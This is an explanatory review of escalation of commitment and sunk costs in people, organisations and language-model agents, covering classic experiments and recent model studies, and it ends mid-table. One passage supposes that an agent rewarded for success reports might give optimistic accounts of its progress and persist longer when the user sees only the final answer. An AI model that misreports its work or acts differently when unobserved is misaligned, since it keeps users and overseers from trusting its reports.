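# Escalation of commitment in AI agents and in decisions to deploy AI

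## What is escalation of commitment, and when is it a mistake to carry on?

Escalation of commitment is the tendency to keep investing in a failing course of action because of what has already gone into it, when stopping would be better. The organisational psychologist Barry Staw first described it in 1976, after an experiment on business students. A standard example is Concorde, the supersonic airliner that the British and French governments kept funding after it was clear that it would not be profitable. Researchers now study the same tendency in artificial intelligence. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025), for instance, looked for it in language models, the text-producing programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An AI system working alone on a long task might continue with an approach that has stopped working, and a company might keep using an AI system that has never worked well. Carrying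 on is quite often reasonable, so it helps to establish first when it is a mistake.

A sunk cost is money, time or effort already spent that no later choice can recover. Having sunk costs is not irrational, but letting them sway a later choice is a problem, which economists call the sunk cost effect. Someone who no longer wants to see an opera but goes because she paid $100 for the ticket shows this effect. Few people would call this escalation, because escalation also requires a failing project and a further investment to make in it.

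Experiments on escalation also differ from those on sunk costs. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski (2025), in *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost*, point out that the classic escalation studies do not explicitly vary the sunk cost. Participants hear that their first investment has gone badly and then decide about a second, so findings from those studies do not necessarily apply to sunk costs, or vice versa.

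Quitting can also be a mistake. In *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* (2023), people played a poker-like card game for real money and repeatedly chose between paying to see another card and dropping out. Players who had made the earlier bets themselves were more prone to stay in too long, while those who had taken over bets from the computer were more prone to drop out of hands worth playing. Anything that makes people more willing to stop may therefore reduce the first error but increase the second.

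### The decision rule

The standard rule looks only forward. Continue only if

p × V − C > A

where p is the probability of success, V the payoff if the project succeeds, C the cost still to come, and A the value of the best alternative, which may simply be to stop.

Suppose a company has spent $10 million on a project that now has a 30% chance of bringing in $8 million, and that the alternative to continuing is worth nothing. The expected payoff is 0.3 × $8 million, or $2.4 million. The company should compare this with the cost of finishing and ignore the $10 million already spent. If finishing will cost another $4 million, continuing is worth minus $1.6 million, and the company should stop. If finishing will cost only $1 million, continuing is worth $1.4 million, and the company should go on.

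In the second case, the company should continue even though it will lose money overall, having paid $11 million for a prize of at most $8 million. Stopping fixes the loss at $10 million, while continuing reduces the expected loss to $8.6 million. But if the same last million could earn a net $2 million elsewhere, the company should drop the project.

Past spending often reduces the cost of finishing a project. Arkes and Blumer, in their 1985 paper *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, quote a nuclear industry executive who hoped to get "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground" before opponents could object, because nobody would then stop the plants. They call that reasoning irrational, and it is if the argument is only that the money has been spent. But nobody has to buy the steel again, and if little is left to pay, finishing may be the right choice.

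This is why persistence near the end of a project proves little by itself. Conlon and Garland (1993), in *The Role of Project Completion Information in Resource Allocation Decisions*, noticed that earlier experiments had not separated money spent from progress made, because participants who had spent 90% of the budget also had a project that was 90% complete. Their second experiment varied the two separately and asked 226 business students how likely they would be to authorise another $1 million for a research project. The average likelihood was 58% when the project was 90% complete and 40% when it was 10% complete. Whether $1 million or $9 million had already been spent made almost no difference. Conlon and Garland did not conclude that the students were being sensible. Finishing may have replaced profit as the goal, and in this scenario a competitor was already selling a better product.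 Being close to the end lowers C but does not raise V.

The rule also assumes a single payment. Suppose the company could pay $1 million of the $4 million now for a trial that reveals whether the project will work, and the other $3 million later, only if the trial shows that it will. Continuing is now worth −1 + 0.3 × (8 − 3), or plus $0.5 million, compared with minus $1.6 million under the single payment. The difference is the value of being able to stop after the trial. O'Brien and Folta (2009) make a similar argument about firms deciding whether to leave an industry. Staying keeps open the option of future profits, so an expected value slightly below zero is not yet a reason to leave.

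### When past spending does bear on the choice

*Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (McAfee, Mialon and Mialon, 2010) argues that people who respond to sunk costs are often behaving rationally, for reasons to do with information, reputation, and limits on money and time.

Past investment matters most as evidence of how much more a project needs, and that evidence can favour either continuing or stopping. If someone is searching ten files for a fault that must be in one of them, the chance that the next file contains it rises from one in ten at the start to one in two after eight clean files, which is a good reason to continue. But if a repair tends to work within the first few tries or not at all, each failure makes the next try less promising. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, a long review of this literature by the essayist Gwern, quotes McAfee and colleagues' observation that past investment is irrelevant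 to a firm's decision only when the chance of finishing with the next unit of spending never changes, which is a special case.

A person who has forgotten why she began a project can still see how much she invested in it, and may reasonably infer that she had good reasons to start. Baliga and Ely modelled this in *Mnemonomics* (2011) and tested it in the laboratory. When participants had full information, they were less willing to finish a project the more it had already cost. When the experimenters restricted what participants could remember, the pattern reversed.

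Whether reputation is a good reason to carry on is more contested. A manager who abandons a project gives colleagues evidence about the judgement that launched it. In *The Sunk Cost "Fallacy" Is Not a Fallacy*, Doody (2020) compares a man who deliberately bought a $100 opera ticket, and feels some pull to use it, with a man who was accidentally given the ticket instead of a $100 note in his change, and feels none, although he lost the same amount. Doody infers that the pull comes from wanting to tell a story about one's past choices that reflects well on oneself, and he thinks this is a reasonable concern for creatures who depend on others' trust. One can object that he has added another benefit to the payoff without refuting the rule that sunk costs should be ignored. He anticipates this objection, noting that describing a case where someone is paid well to poke themselves in the eye doesn't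 show that eye-poking is rational.

Limits on money and time can favour carrying on because they make switching harder or less worthwhile. A firm that has spent most of its budget may be unable to afford the replacement it would otherwise prefer. As a deadline approaches, there is less time to make up for what is lost by starting again, so carrying on becomes more attractive.

Other defences of persistence are looser. IESE Business School's *No, honoring sunk costs is not always irrational* (2025) summarises an argument that people often have no settled preference between two options, and that sticking with the one they picked gives them consistency and stability. Its examples include Apple's Lisa, a $10,000 computer that failed in 1983 but whose graphical interface was carried over to the Macintosh. But nobody deciding whether to continue the Lisa during its development could have counted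 on the Macintosh, and many failed products contribute nothing to later ones.

### Testing for a true effect

If past spending can carry information, strain a budget or change the cost of finishing, then persisting after a heavy investment doesn't by itself show whether someone is making a mistake. A proper test varies past spending while keeping the future value of each option the same. *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell, 2020) gives a formal definition, in which a person chooses between X and Y after sinking an amount r into something connected with X, and r doesn't change the value of either option. The person shows the sunk cost effect if they are more likely to choose X than they would be if they had sunk nothing.

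Their experiment follows the definition closely. Participants counted letters in blocks of Latin text to earn a lottery ticket with a 10% chance of $10. They then got an unexpected offer to swap it for a ticket with a 20% chance of the same $10. They had no good financial reason to refuse, yet 23% of the 268 people who had earned their original ticket kept it. In a second group of 197 people, who received the 10% ticket without working for it, 7% kept it. The second group gives a measure of the endowment effect, people's tendency to value things merely because they own them. The work itself seems to have added the remaining 16 percentage points.

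Such comparisons are rare outside the laboratory because people who pay more for something usually wanted it more to begin with. Guenzel (2025), in *In Too Deep*, avoided this problem by studying mergers in which the buyer pays with a fixed number of its own shares. Stock market movements between signing and completion change the dollar price of these deals for reasons unrelated to the business being bought. Buyers whose cost rose this way were later slower to sell the business. Going from the lower to the upper quartile of these cost shocks cut the rate of sale by 8 to 9%. Market movements after completion, which could no longer change the price, had no such effect.

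Controlled experiments do not always find a large sunk-cost effect. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues charged 1,806 people a randomly drawn price to enter a counting task. People spent about 14 minutes on the task on average, and paying $2 more made them continue for only about a minute longer. Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2022), in *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, found the sunk-cost bias in hypothetical scenarios, but in their actual investment task a larger first investment made people less likely to continue.

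*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) applied the same design to a language model, gpt-oss-120B. The model was given short scenarios with and without a sentence about prior investment, and the sentence made essentially no difference, compared with an effect of around 35 percentage points in humans. But the model was told outright that continuing had poor prospects and made only one decision, whereas a model in the middle of a long task has to work out its prospects for itself.

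### What an agent is, and why it might carry on

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps by calling tools and reading the results. The model only reads and writes text. Ordinary software called the harness passes it messages, carries out its tool calls and can end its work. The model's context is the text it reads before each step, including the record of its earlier actions. A run is one attempt at a task, from first step to last.

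Suppose the task is to repair the payment code of an online shop. The harness puts the request into the context. The model writes a command to open a file, and the harness opens it and adds the contents to the context. The model then writes a change, and the harness runs the shop's tests and adds the failure report to the context. The model reads the updated context and tries again. The run ends when the model declares the job finished or gives up, or when the harness reaches a limit on steps, time or money.

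Between steps, the model remembers nothing except through its context, so the effort an agent has spent can influence its next move only as text. (Some agents keep notes in files, but the notes affect a step only once the model reads them.) An experimenter can edit this text to change the agent's past while leaving almost everything else the same, which no psychologist can do with a human manager. The experimenter has to choose carefully what to remove, because a record of forty failed repairs shows which repairs fail as well as how much effort the agent has spent. Deleting the whole record would therefore also change the agent's prospects. A fair comparison keeps the evidence and removes only the signs of effort.

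Suppose that after sixty steps the agent's approach has a 5% chance of working, and a different approach would have a 40% chance for the same effort. If the agent tries the old approach again, it may do so for three different reasons.

The agent may give weight to past effort. In that case, it judges the chances of success correctly for both options but stays with its current approach because it has already spent sixty steps on it. With the same prospects and no such history, it would switch. Only this case is escalation of commitment in the strict sense.

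The agent may be too optimistic about the future. It gives the old approach a 70% chance of success, and at that figure the decision rule recommends continuing, as it would for a newcomer with the same estimate. The error is in the estimate, and comparing the agent's predictions with how often such runs succeed would reveal it.

An agent may also fail to act on a correct judgement. For example, it may write that its approach is not working and then try another variation of it in the same step. What a model writes about its prospects does not necessarily drive its next action, so better estimates might not help, but a limit enforced by the harness might.

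From outside, all three look like a sixty-first attempt, and more than one can be present at once. Arkes and Blumer found that people who had incurred a sunk cost also rated the project's chances higher than people who had not, which means that past effort can influence a decision by making people more optimistic. In such a case, varying the history would reveal the influence of the past, but only a separate question about the odds would show whether it came through optimism.

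People may also carry on without judging whether they should. Gwern suggests in *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* that much apparent sunk cost bias is thoughtlessness, in which people fail to assess the old project's value rather than overestimate it, and that one known remedy is to make the costs of continuing explicit. An AI agent can make the same mistake, because most harnesses continue to another step by default and don't require the model to consider whether that step is worth taking.

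## Why do people and organisations escalate?

In Staw's 1976 experiment, 240 undergraduates at the University of Illinois played the finance chief of a company in decline. The company had an extra $10 million to develop one of its two divisions, Consumer Products or Industrial Products. Some participants chose the division themselves, while others read that another financial officer had chosen it. Everyone then saw five years of results in which the chosen division had returned to profit while the other kept declining, or the reverse. Participants then split another $20 million between the two divisions, and Staw measured how much went to the division that had received the first $10 million.

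People who had picked the division themselves and had seen it do badly gave it $13.07 million on average, compared with the $10 million it would get from an even split. The other three groups averaged between $8.35 million and $9.43 million. Staw attributed this to self-justification, meaning that people put more money into the failing division to show that they had been right to pick it.

Most later attempts to repeat the experiment have not found this pattern. Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025), in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, ran the same task online with 400 Americans. As in the original, participants gave more to a division they had chosen themselves. But bad results made them give less, and responsibility mattered no more after bad results than after good ones. The figures below are average allocations to the first-chosen division,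 in millions of dollars.

| First decision and its results | Staw's students | Online replication |
|---|---|---|
| Own decision, bad results | 13.07 | 8.41 |
| Own decision, good results | 9.18 | 11.49 |
| Someone else's decision, bad results | 9.43 | 6.99 |
| Someone else's decision, good results | 8.35 | 9.02 |

In the replication, the participants expected to escalate moved more than half of the money to the other division. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, 2021) reports a Polish version with 365 participants. It found no effect of responsibility, and participants again favoured the division that was doing well. This version omitted a step from the original, in which the responsible participants wrote a short justification of their first choice. If self-justification drives the effect, that step could matter. Results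 from other attempts are mixed. Białek and colleagues list one that found escalation in simulated management decisions, one that did not find it in marketing, and one that found it among German but not Chinese participants. *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action* (Martens and Orzen, 2021) redesigned the experiment to meet the standards of experimental economics. Its participants did react differently to bad news when they had made the first investment and the news came with a financial loss.

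Even where responsibility has an effect, self-justification may not be the reason. Someone who picks Consumer Products presumably thinks it is the better division, while many of those who inherit that choice would have picked the other one. The responsible group therefore starts with a more favourable view of the division, which can explain why it invests more without any need for self-justification. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009), in *Preference-based escalation*, tested this in two experiments. Participants who had not made the first decision but agreed with it reinvested about as much as those who had made it. Once the researchers controlled for preferences, responsibility had no further effect.

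### The unfinished aircraft and the theatre tickets

Arkes and Blumer varied whether money had already been spent, whereas Staw kept the amount fixed. In their best-known question, students imagined being president of an airline company that had put $10 million into developing a plane that radar cannot detect. The project was 90% complete when another firm began selling such a plane, which was faster and far more economical. Asked whether to spend the last 10% of the budget, 41 of 48 students (85%) said yes. Other students read that no work had begun and that an employee had suggested spending the company's last $1 million of research funds on such a plane, against the same competitor. Only 10 of 60 (17%) said yes. Arkes and Blumer then raised the figure in this second version to $10 million, in case a $1 million plane had sounded shoddy, and again 10 of 60 said yes.

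The gap is very large, but the first company's project is also nearly finished, and Conlon and Garland's results suggest that being close to completion matters far more than the money already spent. The aircraft question is therefore better evidence that people like to finish things than that they continue because of what they have spent.

Using the same question, they found that a sunk cost makes people more optimistic. New groups rated the plane's chance of financial success from 0 to 100, and the average was 41 among those with the nearly finished plane and 34 among those starting afresh. The researchers could not tell whether the higher estimate led people to continue or people raised it to fit a decision they had already made.

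In a theatre experiment with real money, Arkes and Blumer randomly charged the first 60 people who asked for a season ticket at the Ohio University Theater either the full price of $15 or a discounted $13 or $8. They excluded six buyers who had come as couples and collected colour-coded ticket stubs after each play. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the two discount groups. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly.

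The design is clean because buyers paid randomly assigned prices for tickets that were equally useful to everyone. But the evidence is thin, because each group had fewer than 20 people, the differences only just passed a one-sided significance test, and a $7 discount had no more effect than a $2 one. If the effect is real, it wore off within months.

Another of their questions is weaker evidence than it looks. Students imagined having bought a $100 ski trip to Michigan and a $50 trip to Wisconsin for the same weekend, and expecting to enjoy Wisconsin more. Of 61 students, 33 chose Michigan, apparently because it had cost more. But in a later version, students imagined having won the trips in a radio contest and paid nothing, and 44 of 86 still chose Michigan. Many of them may have taken the higher price as a sign of a better trip.

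### The proposed mechanisms

Self-justification theory applies the idea of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding two beliefs that clash. Suppose a manager who believes she is competent learns that her project is failing. She can ease the discomfort by admitting a mistake or by investing more in the hope of proving herself right. The theory predicts escalation after bad results, mainly among people who made the original decision. It also suggests that these people will look for flattering information. Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2011) tested this in three experiments and found no bias in what people searched for. One of the experiments was a larger repeat of an often-cited 1987 study that had reported such a bias.

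Arkes and Blumer found only partial support for the idea that personal involvement contributes to escalation. When they described the aircraft company as "Acme Airlines" instead of making the reader its president, the share willing to finish the plane fell from 85% to 64%, so most people with nothing to justify still wanted to continue.

They preferred the explanation that people avoid stopping because they dislike admitting that the money was wasted. In one question, students had two identical TV dinners in the oven, one bought for $3 and one for $5, and could eat only one. Most had no preference, but 21 chose the $5 dinner and only 2 the $3 dinner. Rekar and Perat (2024), in *Effect of Cognitive Reflection on Escalation of Commitment*, describe a version of this idea in which people overextend the rule "waste not". The rule is good advice while the money is still in hand, but people keep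 applying it after the money has gone. This account predicts that people will hold on to whatever they would visibly have to throw away, whoever bought it.

Glen Whyte argued in 1986 that prospect theory can explain escalation without self-justification. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, describes how people choose under risk. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further dollar lost hurts less than the one before, so losing $10 million is less than twice as painful as losing $5 million. To someone who has already lost a lot, a slightly larger loss therefore matters little compared with breaking even.

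Suppose a loss of x million dollars feels like −√x and a gain of x million feels like +√x. A company has lost $9 million, and another $1 million would buy an 8% chance of a $10 million payoff, which would bring it back to zero. The expected payoff is only $0.8 million, so the company should stop. But stopping feels like −√9, or −3, while continuing feels slightly better, at 0.08 × 0 + 0.92 × (−√10), or about −2.9. A newcomer with no losses would compare zero with 0.08 × √9 − 0.92 × √1, or about −0.7, and would refuse. They judge the same bet differently only because the company is still counting the $9 million it has already lost. Arkes and Blumer cite a similar pattern at the racetrack, where long shots are most popular in the last race of the day, when many bettors are behind.

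On this account, escalation should depend on whether the options are described as losses and whether continuing is a gamble that could recover everything. Who made the first decision should not matter, as long as the decision-maker measures outcomes from the position before the loss. Both theories may be partly right. In 1986 Davis and Bobko found that responsibility had no effect on commitment when they described the situation in positive terms.

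Conlon and Garland suggest that finishing becomes the goal. If so, people will persist more as a project nears completion, even when spending stays the same and the finished product is not worth having. Neither dissonance nor loss framing gives a reason to expect this.

Regret may also explain escalation, but it can work in either direction, because people may fear giving up just before success or losing even more by staying. In another of their replications, Dhanda and colleagues asked people to imagine a $10 bet on whether a bus would arrive soon. Among those who would learn the outcome whatever they did, people who had made the bet themselves expected more regret than people who had taken it over, both about dropping the bet (5.50 against 4.70 on a ten-point scale) and about continuing and losing (7.32 against 6.10). The two effects roughly cancelled out, and responsibility did not make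 people more willing to continue.

In all these accounts, escalation leaves decision-makers worse off by their own standards. Economists have offered another explanation, in which the manager benefits at the owners' expense. Suppose a project manager learns privately that finishing her project will lose the company $1 million. If she stops, the owners will conclude that she chose badly and she will lose a $50,000 bonus. If she continues, the failure will not surface for three years, by which time she expects to have another job, so continuing is better for her. Kanodia, Bushman and Dickhaut set out an argument of this kind in 1989, based on reputation and on managers knowing things that owners do not. If the owners can see the same evidence, or if the manager loses nothing by stopping, this kind of escalation should disappear. The manager in the example has no mistaken beliefs about the project,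 so teaching her about sunk costs would not change her decision.

Managers may have reason to worry that quitting will make them look bad. In experiments with 2,754 American adults, Umphres (2020) found that people rated decision-makers who escalated after a prior investment as more competent, warm and confident than those who withdrew. Without a prior investment, the ratings reversed. Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021), in *Staying the Course*, argue from three further experiments that people who escalate are both more trusted and more trustworthy. If so, an organisation that promotes people who see things through may be choosing employees who are reliable but bad at judging failing projects.

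Overspending can also happen without any of these motives. *The Dynamics of Escalation Phenomenon* (Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues, 1988) simulates repeated funding decisions. Investment overshoots the point where costs equal benefits even though no one in the simulation makes a decision error, so a large loss is weak evidence of bias.

### How the causes change over a project's life

In 1987, Staw and Jerry Ross sorted the causes of escalation into four groups. Project causes are features of the project, such as a large expected payoff or the cost of closing it down. Psychological causes include self-justification and loss framing. Social causes come from other people, such as a need to save face or a team's loyalty to its members. Organisational causes include internal politics, jobs that depend on the project, and slowness to change direction. Staw and Ross suggested that project causes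 matter most at the start and that the others take over as results get worse.

They later examined this in a case study of the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island, New York. The Long Island Lighting Company announced the plant in 1966 at an expected cost of about $75 million. By the time the company gave up the plant in 1989, the project had cost more than $5 billion and had never entered commercial service.

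Shoreham began as an ordinary business decision, at a time when demand for electricity was growing and nuclear power looked cheap. As delays and costs mounted through the 1970s, the company's managers had more and more public promises to defend, and the plant was nearly ready according to each new forecast. Opposition hardened after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, and local and state officials eventually refused to take part in evacuation planning, without which the plant could not open normally. By then Shoreham made up so much of the company's assets that cancelling the plant could have bankrupted the company. The company withdrew under a settlement with New York State that let it recover much of the money from its customers.

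The threat of bankruptcy if the project stopped makes A, the value of the best alternative in the decision rule, very low. Even a manager with no attachment to the plant might therefore have carried on in 1985. The project had begun with misjudged costs and perhaps continued out of self-defence, but by then stopping really was dangerous. A single case can't establish how much each cause contributed, particularly as the researchers reconstructed it with the four groups already in mind. But it does show why a psychological remedy might work in the fifth year of a project but not in the twentieth.

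*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012), a meta-analysis organised around the same four groups, pooled the results of many studies from about 35 years of research. Most of the suspected causes had some connection with escalation. People escalated more when they had sunk more money or time, when they were responsible for the first decision, when the project threatened their ego, and when it was close to completion. They escalated less when they had information about other uses for the money and when they anticipated regret.

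The social causes varied more in how strongly they were linked to escalation. Group cohesion had the strongest link, while public evaluation of the decision and resistance from others had very weak ones. This doesn't fit well with the idea that people escalate to save face, even though observers do seem to reward escalation. Few studies had looked at organisational causes, but of those causes, conflicts of interest between managers and owners had the clearest effect.

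The meta-analysis therefore supports several mechanisms but gives no basis for choosing between them. It also predates the replications described above, so its finding on responsibility rests partly on a literature whose founding result has since proved hard to repeat. In a 2018 review, Sleesman and colleagues examined how escalation works in individuals, teams and whole organisations. Most laboratory studies capture only the individual, usually through a vignette, a short written scenario that asks for a single decision and so differs greatly from the last years of Shoreham.

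### What each mechanism would predict for a language model

Language models learn from text by and about people who have careers to protect and regret to avoid, though the models themselves have no careers and, as far as anyone knows, feel no regret. That text includes many stories of managers who doubled down, and many textbooks that use Concorde to warn against doing so. A model could imitate the managers and escalate, or it could follow the textbooks and stop, perhaps even when it should continue. Which it does may depend on how much the situation looks like an exam question. A tidy paragraph about a failing division looks like one, but a fortieth failed attempt to repair the online shop's payment code does not.

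If the model has learned to imitate self-justification, it should commit more after bad results when the earlier decision is described as its own than when it is described as someone else's. A study can test this by telling the model who made the earlier decision, as *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) does, or by letting the model make it, as *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* does in its repetition of Staw's task. The second method is more realistic but has the weakness that Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found in the human version. A model that picked Consumer Products had some reason in its prompt or training to prefer it, and will still have that reason when it chooses again. A fair comparison would give other copies of the model someone else's decision that they would have made themselves.

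If loss framing causes escalation, it should make no difference whether the model made the original decision. The model should gamble more when the prompt describes the options as losses than when it describes the same payoffs as gains, and it should be especially likely to choose long shots that could recover everything.

If being close to completion drives escalation, an agent should be more likely to persist at step nine of ten than at step one, even if the resources still needed and the chance of success are the same. Agents could learn this tendency through imitation, but they could also learn it through rewards. Developers reward agents for finishing tasks, so an agent may keep going even when the finished product has lost its value.

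If an agent is averse to waste, it should be slower to abandon an approach when that means deleting the code it has written than when the code can stay in an unused folder. Studies of people offer little guidance on whether effort alone is enough to cause a sunk cost effect. Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) note that researchers still dispute whether mental work does so, and that direct attempts to repeat one early finding failed.

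The conflict between managers and owners may apply to AI agents surprisingly well. An agent well into a task usually knows more about how the work is going than the person who assigned it. If its training rewarded reports of success more than honest reports of failure, it could behave like the manager with the bonus without having any feelings about the project. It would then probably carry on longer, or describe its progress more optimistically, when the user will see only the final answer than when they can read every step.

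Training could also pass on the social cause of escalation to AI models. Developers often train models using people's ratings of the models' answers. If those people admire persistence, as Umphres's participants did, a model could learn to persist because doing so earns higher ratings. In that case, models should escalate more after this training than before it.

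## Do language models show the bias when asked about an investment?

Researchers have given language models investment questions like those psychologists give people, and most of the models have abandoned the failing project, often more readily than people do. Two results from a 2025 paper suggest that models can show the bias. These results would matter a great deal if they were sound, because they involve models working in pairs and models playing a detailed professional role, and developers commonly use models in both ways.

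### Staw's experiment with a model as the manager

For *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger ran 6,500 trials across four studies of o4-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. Asking one model the same few questions thousands of times shows precisely how that model answers them. It tells us much less about other models or wordings than 6,500 human participants would tell us about people.

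In the first study, the model played the finance chief in Staw's experiment. When the division chosen first had done badly, the model gave it $4.65 million of the next $20 million if the model had made that choice, and $5.18 million if someone else had. In both cases, about three-quarters of the money went to the other division. The model gave slightly less to the failing division when the model had made the first choice, whereas Staw's students and the participants in the replication by Dhanda and colleagues gave more to a division they had picked themselves.

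This is good evidence that o4-mini doesn't defend its own choices in Staw's task. It is weaker evidence of good judgement, because the task has no correct answer. Nobody tells the decision-maker what either division will earn in future, and extra money might help most in a division that has had five bad years.

In the second study, the model advised a vice-president who had an investment plan. Barkett and colleagues again report little escalation. The vice-president's plan accounted for 28% of the variation in the model's responses, compared with 20% for the division's past results. We can't tell from these percentages alone whether the model was deferring to the vice-president or giving good advice. A good adviser's responses should also depend heavily on the plan, because a good adviser supports sensible plans and opposes bad ones.

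### Two results that point the other way

The third study paired two AI agents after a first investment had gone badly. Either one agent, acting as vice-president, heard the other's advice and then decided alone, or the two decided jointly as equals. Barkett and colleagues report escalation in 115 of 249 trials (46.2%) when the vice-president decided, and in 249 of 251 trials (99.2%) when the agents decided as equals. Developers often have several agents check each other's work, so a result like this would be alarming.

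The paper's other figures don't fit it. The average share of the money going to Consumer Products appears as 0.462 for the first arrangement, 0.992 for the second and 0.487 overall. The two groups are almost the same size, so the overall average should be about 0.728. The group figures are the escalation rates written as decimals, which suggests that someone copied them into the wrong column. That might be harmless, because an overall share near one half would be compatible with a lot of escalation if the failing division was sometimes Consumer Products and sometimes Industrial Products.

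Another discrepancy is harder to explain. According to the paper, each group would have had about 68 escalations if the arrangement made no difference. But the reported counts add up to 364 escalations, so the expected number is about 182 per group. Sixty-eight is half of the 136 trials in which the agents did not escalate. The paper's discussion also counts this study, along with the first two, as evidence of rational decision-making, shortly before it describes near-universal escalation among equals. Perhaps someone swapped the labels for escalating and not escalating during the analysis. In that case the equals escalated in only 2 of 251 trials, and the finding reverses. This is a guess, but until someone checks it against the original trial records, the 99.2% figure is not usable evidence about teams of agents.

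In the fourth study, the model played an executive whose professional identity was tied to the underperforming Division A. The prompt added organisational and personal pressures, including a financial stake in the division. Across 2,000 trials, the model gave Division A an average of 68.95% of a $50 million budget, and at least 60% in more than 97% of trials.

Barkett and colleagues compare this average with an even split, which they treat as neutral. But the study did not test the model on the same two divisions with an ordinary job description, without the identity and the pressures. In that case the model would probably have given the failing division less than half the money, since it gave only about a quarter in the first study, which had no such role. The role may therefore have changed the model's behaviour by even more than the paper claims.

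It is less clear what the role changed. An executive whose own finances depend on Division A has a reason to fund it even if the company has never spent money on it, just as a manager has a reason to finish a bad project if her bonus depends on it. The model may have been accurately portraying a self-interested executive, without regard for past investment. To show escalation in the strict sense, the experimenters would have had to remove the earlier investment, keep the executive's personal stake, and see whether the allocation fell.

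The spread of the answers is odd as well. The lower quartile and the median are both exactly 64.61%, and the upper quartile and the maximum are both exactly 83.60%. At least a quarter of the answers must therefore equal each of those values, and the reported average is close to what a mixture of the two would produce. The model seems to have given the same couple of allocations repeatedly. The paper's very large test statistics show that it did so reliably, but a second prompt would have been more informative than another thousand trials of the first. The paper also attributes about 44% of the variation in behaviour to the identity framing, which can't be right because every trial had the same framing.

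The fourth study shows that a model that abandons a failing division under a plain description will invest heavily in one if the prompt gives it a character who would. An agent whose instructions are written in the voice of a project's proud founder is therefore likely to act as that founder would.

### Whose decision it was, and how much had been spent

The broadest test dates from 2024. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* covers 20 models from eight developers and 30 biases. In its escalation test, the model reads about a past decision, sees evidence that the decision should have been different, and states how strongly it intends to change it, from 0% to 100%. One version attributes the decision to the model and the other to someone else. Each model answered 1,000 such pairs, set in 200 management scenarios. The score for a pair is

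(intention to change another's decision − intention to change one's own) ÷ the larger of the two

A model that answers 50% for someone else's decision and 40% for its own scores 0.2. A positive score means the model sticks more firmly to decisions described as its own.

GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading general model, averaged 0.12 on escalation. It scored 0.60 on anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate, and 0.48 on framing, where a change of wording alters a judgement. Across all the models, escalation ranked 21st of the 30 biases. These scores exaggerate small differences near the bottom of the scale, because the calculation divides by the larger answer. A model that moves from 10% to 0% gets the maximum score of 1, the same as one that moves from 100% to 0%.

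Two of the 30 biases, status-quo bias and the disposition effect, were strongly reversed in the models compared with people. Status-quo bias is the preference for leaving things as they are, and the disposition effect is investors' tendency to sell shares that have risen and keep those that have fallen. The models of 2024 seem to have favoured change more than people do, which fits poorly with the idea that they had learned a general reluctance to give things up. But all of these models are now well out of date, and the test described decisions they had not made themselves.

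Later work sometimes cites this test as evidence about sunk costs. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) says the test found that models recommend continuing failing projects when the prompt mentions sunk costs. But the test varied who had made the decision, and never compared money spent with no money spent. *CogBias* reused the same tests on three models and reports most results for judgement biases as a group, with no separate figure for escalation. It also tested telling the models to think carefully and rely only on objective facts and expected outcomes. This made judgement biases worse overall, lowering the models' agreement with the answers they gave without biasing information by 4.4 percentage points. The effect varied a lot, reducing some biases and worsening others, so it is unclear whether an instruction to be rational would help with escalation.

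*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, by Joy Bose, provides the cleanest result on sunk costs themselves and finds almost no effect. The experiment covered twelve combinations of conditions, with 160 answers in each. In nine of them, adding a sentence about earlier investment did not change the rate of continuing. In the other three, the rate changed by at most 1.9 percentage points, or about three answers out of 160, and in two of those three the model continued less often after an investment.

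Other models behave similarly. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Pagliaro (2026) tested eight models for eleven biases and found sunk-cost effects that ranged from weak to negligible. Pagliaro also separated ordinary statistical uncertainty from uncertainty due to how the question is phrased. For most of the biases, phrasing contributed more uncertainty, so a small effect measured with one wording may disappear or grow with another. Other results are more mixed. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) cite one earlier paper that found little sensitivity to sunk costs and another, from 2026, in which the effect varied in strength and direction across models and conditions.

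### Models that have read the experiment

A psychology student who has studied the sunk cost fallacy makes a poor participant in an experiment on it. Language models are even worse participants, because their training text includes the classic experiments, the typical results and many explanations of what the participants got wrong. A model that gives the typical human answer may have the same bias, or it may be reproducing a result it has read about. If it gives the rational answer instead, it may be weighing costs and benefits, or it may have recognised the question and recalled that sunk costs should be ignored.

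Bose tried to separate these possibilities by varying the prompts in two ways. "Named" prompts identified the psychological experiment, while "blind" prompts presented the same task as routine work. "Textbook" versions used the original material, while "invented" versions kept the structure but replaced the content, for example with made-up business projects. If an effect appears only in named prompts, the label is causing it. If it appears with the textbook material but not with invented material, the model is probably recalling the original.

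The clearest example of the design is Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which several actors give the same wrong answer about the length of a line and the real participant often agrees with them. In Bose's version, the model reads the actors' answers before giving its own. The table gives the results for gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model with publicly available weights, on conformity, framing and sunk costs.

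| Effect, in percentage points | Blind, textbook | Named, textbook | Blind, invented | Named, invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 0 | 83.3 | 0 | 39.2 |
| Framing | 2.0 | 61.9 | 1.9 | 78.7 |
| Sunk cost | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

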